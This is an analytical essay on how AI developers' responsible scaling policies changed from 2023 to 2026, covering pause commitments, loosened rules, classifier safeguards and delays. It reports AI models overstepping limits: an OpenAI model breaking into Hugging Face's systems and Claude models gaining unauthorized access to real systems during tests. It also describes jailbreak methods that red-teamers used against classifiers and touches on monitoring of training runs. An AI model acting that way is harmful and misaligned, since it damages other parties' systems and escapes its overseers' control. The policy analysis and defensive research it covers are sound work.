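Ideally, a company would name its tests, the scores at which it would stop, and the safeguards it would then use, with reasons to expect them to work. It would also have a plan for dealing with competitors that ignored such policies. As the commenter saw it, Anthropic had instead promised to improve its security and work out the rest later. The company had not yet defined what it would require for ASL-4, the level at which the danger of losing control of AI would become serious.

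Another participant defended Anthropic, saying that nobody could write much better commitments because the necessary science did not exist. The critic mostly agreed, but argued that if no one could write a good enough RSP, METR and Anthropic should tell governments that the field was immature, that voluntary commitments were clearly insufficient, and that the world might need to pause for decades.

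Hubinger replied that he was defending RSPs in general rather than Anthropic's in particular, and that he wanted public pressure to improve the existing policies. He repeated that he supported people who made stronger demands. His post supports this by listing steps that might fail without advocacy. Still, his title makes a claim about what RSPs are, and in October 2023 Anthropic was the only major developer with one.

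Joe Collman, another commenter, proposed that advocates test companies' sincerity by asking each one to accept conditions it did not already expect to meet. If every company refused, he wrote, RSPs would amount to a way to avoid a pause. He saw a serious danger that safety advocates would accept a policy they thought implied a later pause, and that companies would then reinterpret it when it mattered.

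### A promise, a law and a public position

The two sides often talked past each other because "RSP" could mean a company's promise, a law, or a statement about what safety requires. An argument about one of these may have little bearing on the others.

An RSP is a voluntary promise, so it depends on a company's willingness to lose ground to competitors. Objections about enforcement and escape clauses apply fully. Christiano still saw value in such promises because they created urgency and made a pause more likely if safeguards were late. In an October 2023 interview, which a commenter quoted under Hubinger's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized that the company's plan would slow it down only where there was a critical danger.

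If the same conditions were written into law, they would also bind competitors, so a company could stop without falling behind them, at least within one country. Hubinger's plan needed this step, and Karnofsky and Christiano both expected regulation to achieve things that promises could not. Objections about weak tests and missing safeguards would remain, because government enforcement does not fix a bad test. But the objection that companies will break their word would no longer apply in the same way.

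Publishing an RSP can also influence opinion. When a company states the conditions under which AI development would be too dangerous to continue, it makes pausing a more respectable idea, even if it later fails to pause. Karnofsky's hope for consensus rested mostly on this influence. Leahy's fear did too, but he expected officials to conclude that companies had the danger under control. Both men could have been right about different officials, and nobody in the debate had evidence about how officials were interpreting the policies.

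Hubinger's title is easiest to defend if it refers to law. If it refers to voluntary promises, it depends on a company stopping while its rivals continue, and he gave little reason to expect that.

### How the participants judged it later

Commenters returning to Hubinger's post drew much the same distinction. At the start of 2025, one called the post mostly reasonable in retrospect but thought its title was wrong about voluntary RSPs, though it might be roughly right about RSPs imposed by international regulation. Another credited Hubinger with predicting that other companies would adopt similar policies, and noted that governments had mostly failed to turn them into law.

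In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, Hubinger said that people should now give less weight to his original theory because it had always depended heavily on regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. His 2023 post does list mandatory RSPs among the things advocates needed to secure. One commenter questioned Karnofsky's view that regulation had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses, citing the EU's code of practice, under which companies are supposed to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Another participant told a longtime critic that the critic's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine".

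Karnofsky did not think events had vindicated the pause movement. He wrote that governments had been less willing to slow AI than he had hoped, and that he had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He thought this counted even more heavily against campaigning for an immediate pause than against RSPs. The critic answered that he had never expected much support, and that advocates should have spent the intervening years telling policymakers that progress was already too fast. Nobody ran that campaign at the scale he wanted, so it is unclear what it would have achieved.

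### What the companies had promised

Anthropic had just removed its commitment to pause alone if necessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified this mainly by arguing that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down. Karnofsky, who led the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the RSP effort. He recalled that the goals were to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He added that many people in 2023 had wrongly assumed that the aim was a voluntary pause.

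His own writing from the time largely supports him. *We're Not Ready* presents consensus on conditional pauses as a way to get regulation. Critics quoted his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment against him because it described delaying AI development if safeguards were late. But the primer also suggested that companies could include an escape clause, under which they might stop following their commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

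The METR text of September 2023 supports Karnofsky less well. Pausing was the rule in that text, and continuing because of competitors was an exception for "some scenarios", after a company had tried everything else and admitted that it was no longer scaling safely. By 2026, Karnofsky was writing that getting responsible companies to slow down unilaterally had never been part of the model as he saw it, which makes continuing because of competitors much closer to the rule.

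Other texts from 2023 made it sound realistic for one company to pause alone. Christiano listed a higher chance of a pause among the benefits of Anthropic's policy. Hubinger's plan began with companies committing to stop scaling, before any government had acted. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk. The policy's emergency clause was for cases like a reckless rogue state, which are very different from ordinary commercial competition.

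People also relied on what Anthropic's staff told them. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees called the policy an explicit commitment, and said that none of them had made it conditional on other companies doing the same. Karnofsky replied in the same discussion that he was surprised by how few specific examples people had given of who promised what. He had mostly seen people cite an old comment by Hubinger, who insisted that critics were misreading it. Hubinger had written that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, and he maintained that this was true of the text, however the company later changed it. The critic answered that a company has not committed to a condition if it can rewrite that condition at any time.

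Karnofsky can reliably describe his own intentions, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His account of the goals therefore can't show what the company led people to expect.

He also disclosed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had doubted from the start whether companies could meet some of the conditions. He did not think they could protect their model weights against the most capable governments in time if transformative AI came very soon. He supported the requirement anyway, as something to work toward, and assumed that people would "figure something out" if the deadline arrived without regulation. But a reader who took the 2023 policies literally would have expected the company to pause in that case.

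## When revising a framework is learning and when it is retreat

Anthropic calls its policy a living document, meaning one it intends to revise as it learns. Many readers had taken it for a precommitment, a promise people make now because they expect to be tempted later. An example is giving a friend your car keys before a party, which fails if the friend hands them back when you ask.

A framework is useful as a living document because the company can change it easily, but that also weakens it as a precommitment. The two uses conflict most when a safeguard is late and the company would lose its lead by waiting for it. A precommitment is supposed to hold at that point, but by then the company will also have learned a good deal about why the old rule is impractical. Some of what it has learned may be true, but outsiders will have trouble telling that apart from an excuse, and so may the people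 at the company.

A company can keep some flexibility and some constraint by making its test methods easy to update and its duty to stop hard to remove. Anthropic uses the same procedure for all changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so readers may get no advance notice. Karnofsky denied that this made revision easy, since version 3.0 had taken him about a year of effort. But nobody outside the company could have refused the change.

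### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic adopted version 2.0 in October 2024, it admitted to several lapses under version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and in one domain it had not designed them to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing and replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The new rule is looser, but the reason for it came from experience with the old one. Still, doubling the interval was more than a three-day delay called for.

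Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. Instead, it had to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold, using whatever tests it thought best. This raises the burden of proof, because a model's failure on a listed test is no longer enough, but it loosens the requirements for evidence by letting the company choose its tests as it goes.

Anthropic also changed its rule for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2023 that ability would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but from 2024 it triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the ability partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought ASL-3 was necessary at that point. It is believable that the threshold was a placeholder, but Anthropic cited no test result for its change of mind.

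The most important loosening of 2024 came in version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, this version extended the emergency clause to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to press the US government for regulation. The change was easy to miss because Anthropic left it out of the list of notable changes in its log.

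In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programs. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is sensible as a point about design, but Anthropic had now removed the two features that Christiano had praised in 2023, preset tests and the promise about ASL-4.

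Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard already did not cover threats from the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

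Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the biological danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. This may be right, but Anthropic already knew everything the argument relied on when it wrote the standard. Karnofsky later said that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. So the company seems to have changed the rule, just before it came into force, to fit what it could achieve.

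### What replaced the pause commitment

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed that description from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and promised to delay development or release in two situations:

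- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument. It will then match their level of safety, and delay until it can.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in February 2026 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. So neither promise would apply to a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not speed up AI research that much.

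For other safeguards, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two are close at the lower biological threshold, where the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard. They differ greatly at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is a list of projects, such as researching new kinds of security, logging all critical development work and trying harder to break its own safeguards. Completing them all might not enable it to make that argument.

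Version 3.0 also dropped a lower research threshold. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The timing is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of the same ground, and Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year. Even so, the obligation ended just as it was becoming hard to avoid.

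Anthropic also introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it grades itself. It promises to try not to lower a Roadmap goal just because it can't meet it. By April it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security projects and writing an internal report on data retention. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic started with only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed, by the company's own judgment, on October 6, almost three months early.

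Each Risk Report covers all released models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than they do. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors pose the same danger anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists how the policy has changed since the previous report, which makes any loosening easier to spot.

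### Karnofsky's case for revisability

Many supporters accepted version 3.0 with regret, but Karnofsky was enthusiastic. He focused mainly on the old rules' effects inside Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Those thresholds seemed to require protection against governments, which Karnofsky had always doubted was possible in time without halting development or slowing it almost as much. Staff preparing for them could either bet on measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the thresholds were crossed later than expected.

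He also thought the old policy made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, it would have to slow down while its rivals carried on, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. A report that triggers no automatic penalty should be easier to write candidly.

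Any precommitment has this problem, since a heavier penalty gives people more reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting independent evaluators make the finding. Some of that pressure remains under version 3.0, because declaring a model highly capable can still lead to outside review or a delay.

Karnofsky preferred to change the rule early. If Anthropic waited until the rule was about to apply, he argued, other companies would conclude that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought a company pausing alone would look alarmist if its test results were inconclusive. He did not believe any leading company would pause for long under such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting it.

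### Replies to Karnofsky

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to use it, but still called it a broken promise. He wrote that if a commitment depends on what competitors do, a company should say so from the start. The old escape clause had let Anthropic follow a rival across a threshold if the risk Anthropic added was small, but under version 3.0 Anthropic might cross first.

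Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had relied on what Anthropic's staff told him, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. These views are compatible. Karnofsky wanted people to judge a revision by whether the new rule was better, but they also need to know how far they can trust the next rule.

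A company's history helps in judging whether a revision is learning or retreat. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic later abandoned that position, the scaling policy became the new reason not to worry. Anthropic may never have made the first promise officially, so this is weaker evidence than a broken written rule. But if a company drops several assurances when they become hard to keep, people have good reason to discount the next one.

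Another critic argued that people expected a living document to change its safeguards, not to lose its if-then structure. Karnofsky answered that other major projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition and that he had expected the same here. He may well have, but that doesn't help people who chose careers on the understanding that Anthropic would stop.

Williams and Freund, at GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They worried that other companies would copy the loosening without the new reports. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept easily, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap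 goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. This criticism is strong because the difficulty of pausing alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left those out.

### Anthropic's revisions since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It tightened some rules, for example by letting the Trust request outside reviews and by promising to disclose every redaction in a public report. It loosened others, such as the rule that entitled all regular-clearance staff to the unredacted reports. Anthropic now guarantees those reports to a minimum of 200 employees, citing the need to compartmentalize sensitive information as it grows.

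The hardest change to classify as learning or retreat is the new definition of automated AI research, which determines when the delay promises apply. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, to two years' worth in one, also meets it if the causes plausibly include automated research and further acceleration seems likely. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, together they give a 9-fold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain in two. Doubling the pace would therefore take roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

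Anthropic also settled a case that the old wording had left open, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stays the same because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue. The rule is now clearer, but it is also looser for anyone who had read "dramatically accelerate" as covering that case.

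In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when its rules did not require it. In November, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

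This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without a binding rule. Mowshowitz had pledged in April to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. But six weeks is a modest delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but outsiders can't check a condition that depends on what the company's leaders believe.

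### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework rated models from low to critical in each category of risk. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels, which made it clearer when the company had to act. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies. It added a clause, like Anthropic's, that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

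OpenAI announced its next rewrite in August 2026, when its Astra model was already close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. That timing would normally be a bad sign, but OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra and tightened its practice before it had finished the new text. It now requires monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% in computation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that tightens a rule after an accident has clearly learned something, though this accident harmed another company's systems.

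Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added material. In February 2025 it recommended a security level for each threshold, which its first version lacked, and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and a lower tier of thresholds in April 2026. But it wrote in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had reserved the option to do less if their rivals did less.

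| Company and date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Six months between test rounds, up from three | Looser |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A case for safety replaces preset tests | Stricter on proof, looser on evidence |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Escape clause covers ordinary competitors | Looser |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programs | New in scope |
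| Anthropic, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay promised only in two competitive situations | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk Reports cover some internal models | New in scope |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Trust can request outside review | Stricter |
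| Anthropic, July 2026 | New definition of automated AI research | Clearer, partly looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two capability levels replace four | Clearer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed, competitor clause added | Looser |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Mandatory monitoring of the most capable training runs | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold | Clearer |
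| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | New in scope |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Lower tier of thresholds | Stricter |

### Retroactive if-then commitments

People's sense of what is alarming can shift as the technology changes, even if no company changes its framework. One proposed remedy, "retroactive if-then commitments", is to ask what commitments people would have written a few years ago and then act as if they had written them. Its proponent imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims, and argues that models have since done this or come very close.

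The commitments companies actually wrote are a fairer test than imaginary ones, because anyone can now invent a 2020 rule that today's models would break. People in 2020 might also have based their rules on abilities that turned out to be harmless, as Anthropic says it did with self-copying in 2023.

If Anthropic had kept its 2023 policy until May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3, it would have had to define ASL-4 by then or stop scaling. Version 2.1 did add thresholds beyond ASL-3, but GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The original rule would therefore probably have forced the company to rush a definition or pause, while the revised rule required neither. A company could check its own revisions this way by stating in each risk report what the previous version of its policy would have required.

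### How to tell learning from retreat

Five questions help with a disputed revision:

- Did the company learn that the old rule was unnecessary, or only that it was expensive?
- Would the old rule have applied within the next few months?
- Did the company announce the change early enough for outsiders to object?
- Did it list the loosening openly and give a reason that readers can check?
- Does the replacement cost the company anything in the situation for which it wrote the old rule?

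The first question matters most. Anthropic's longer test interval does fairly well on it, because the company found that frequent deadlines were making its tests worse. The exclusion of insiders does badly on timing and notice, and Anthropic's reason for it was available from the start. The broader 2024 escape clause fails on openness, although no model was about to trigger it.

Removing the pause commitment is harder to judge, because Anthropic explained the change at length and before any model had clearly reached the higher thresholds. But Anthropic still recommends much of the same protection for the industry as a whole. It had concluded that providing that protection alone was too great a burden, and had found no evidence that the protection was unnecessary. Publishing the new reports is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing would be. By these standards the change was a retreat,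 though Anthropic was candid about it.

Companies could make such cases easier to judge by applying a loosened rule only to models whose training begins after they announce the change. They could still correct mistakes but could no longer loosen a rule for a model they had already built.

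## Whether the frameworks changed how companies work

A framework might improve a company's behavior even if the company would never pause because of it. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function, meaning a public goal that gets an organization to do work it would otherwise put off.

Suppose a company has announced that any model able to help with biological weapons must be very hard to misuse. Most of the staff may agree with this goal but have more urgent things to do. The announcement makes the work harder to postpone, because everyone at the company knows its leaders have publicly committed to it. A named officer can ask each department what it has done towards the goal. If the company falls short, outsiders may notice, senior managers will be annoyed, and the people responsible may hear about it in their performance reviews.

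Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy got most of its force from the embarrassment of missing a declared goal. In his experience, anyone whose decision endangered such a goal ran into objections and might have to justify the decision to senior people, although the company never put the goal above everything else. If he is right, removing the threat to stop training weakened the policy less than critics fear. But embarrassment only works if outsiders can tell that the company has failed, and a company can avoid it by lowering the goal.

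### Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse

The strongest evidence that a framework can force a company to act is Anthropic's work to meet its ASL-3 deployment standard. The company activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed these protections, though it had not established that it did. It had decided after its previous model to prepare them early, partly to start finding their faults.

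The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes a long series of steps, so a single leaked answer worried the company much less.

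Running a classifier on a commercial product involves much of the company, not only the researchers who train it. Engineers have to build it into the systems that serve customers and keep it fast and cheap. Other staff handle complaints from biologists whose legitimate work it blocks, and decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic's partners also sell access to Claude on their own platforms, so someone has to make sure those platforms run the same protections. These people report to different managers and disagree about how dangerous the models are. Karnofsky, who advised on the effort, recalls that the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work.

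He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak as they are without a policy very similar to this one. He writes that researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of the policy. Anthropic also published a report on how it met the standard. He has often heard colleagues object to a proposed change because the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

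*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that the early classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. They also raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

Anthropic kept working on its classifiers after the launch. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid people to attack the older system and found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text or have the model disguise its answer. They then built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in about 695,000 on the old one. Two is too few to be confident of the improvement, but a two-stage version that uses less compute had almost the same rate, with 5 in 569,000.

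The final version also uses signals from inside the model, which take almost no extra computation to read. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the first redesign, which had needed about 50% more than the original system. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. Over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The model may still be possible to jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

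All of these researchers worked at Anthropic, but their results include enough failures to be believable. The results show that the company built a demanding safeguard and kept improving it. The evidence that the policy was the reason comes mostly from Karnofsky, who helped run the policy. His account is more credible because he admits he is quite unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

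### Mixed results on security

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft by most attackers. The company introduced more than 100 new controls. For example, an employee now needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and the permission was temporary.

Anthropic's most unusual measure was to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights. A large model's weights are so big that copying them out over a slow connection would take a thief a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic called this work a forcing function in its own right, because engineers first had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

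The standard had anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, which only just meets that target, and it used a generous definition that included "security-adjacent roles".

Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic build up its security staff faster, which he considers good. He is less sure about the emphasis on model weights, which may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He also thinks Anthropic would probably have met the version of the standard that excluded sophisticated insiders even without the limits on outgoing data.

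Anthropic had adopted that version eight days before activation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) objected at the time in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcoming the new protections but writing that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. Anthropic worked hard to meet the standard but also changed it, so its compliance is weak evidence of how strongly the original standard would have influenced the company.

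Much of the routine security work came later, in April 2026, when Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, retired old infrastructure and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default.

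The policy may have helped, since Anthropic had published a roadmap with security goals two months earlier. But the company gave other reasons, saying that its new Mythos model was a tempting target for well-resourced attackers and that its staff were using far more AI agents than its old controls could handle.

### Why preparation for ASL-4 stalled

Staff treated ASL-4 with less urgency, as it seemed to call for protection against governments. Karnofsky found its goals "daunting and abstract". In February 2026, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND. RAND had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

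Karnofsky concluded that a good forcing function needs an ambitious but achievable goal. He compares this to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal record works better than aiming for a world record. The old goals came from asking which safeguards would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could build them in time. He had assumed companies would push back on anything impossible. He now also wants goals to be clearly worth the effort in many circumstances, because staff who think a rule is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

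This is sensible advice for getting work done, but a company that chooses goals because they are achievable can meet all of them and still have a model that is too dangerous to build. Under the old approach, a company that met its goal could at least argue that its model was safe enough. Anthropic could aim for what it thought adequate at ASL-3, at a cost it later called reasonable, but it could not do so at ASL-4, and the framework was weakest as a forcing function where the expected danger was greatest.

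### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in August 2026. The 2025 framework requires safeguards before a High-level model is released. Critical-level models also require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

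OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. When it announced on August 7 that it could not rule this out, it paused the internal work that lacked stricter security controls and extended its monitoring beyond training and testing to every use of the model with tools. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

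Further tests settled the matter. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defenses of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

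On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The outer layers of protection would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is the clearest case so far of a threshold slowing a company down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that it might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI had written the rule more than a year earlier, and the extra monitoring followed directly from the finding. Still, only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. Either OpenAI had prepared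 well or it required only the safeguards it could have ready in time, and OpenAI itself decided what was enough.

### What caused the delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| Company and period | What it held up | Reason it gave | Role of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Faulty environments | None stated |
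| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in | None evident at the start |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Astra work without stricter controls | Possible Critical capability | Direct |
| Anthropic, from midsummer | Cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Unauthorized actions during tests | None stated |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security | Unclear |

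OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Astra finding cannot have prompted the pause, because by July 30, a week before that finding, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause training, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also stopped some of its models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had secured them. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, by which time it cited both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for caution.

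Anthropic's summer pause began with the same break-in. After OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The UK AI Security Institute soon reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and shut down its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It did not attribute any of these steps to a threshold in its policy.

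Public pressure grew at the same time, as more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents had also prompted the letter, so it is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the incidents. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

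News reports disagreed about what Anthropic delayed in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that a model's release was delayed by six weeks, but Amodei said the six-week delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The pause in general releases was a separate decision, which Amodei said was due to the need for better classifiers against misuse.

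The pause in releases looks a lot like an if-then commitment, because the release had to wait for a safeguard that the more capable models needed. But Amodei referred to the standard that "we believe more capable models require", without citing a written rule. He explained the pretraining delay similarly, writing that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights before training the next generation, and that no incident had caused the decision. Neither of the two situations in which Anthropic's policy promises a delay seems to fit, since Anthropic had close rivals and could not count on all of them to be equally careful.

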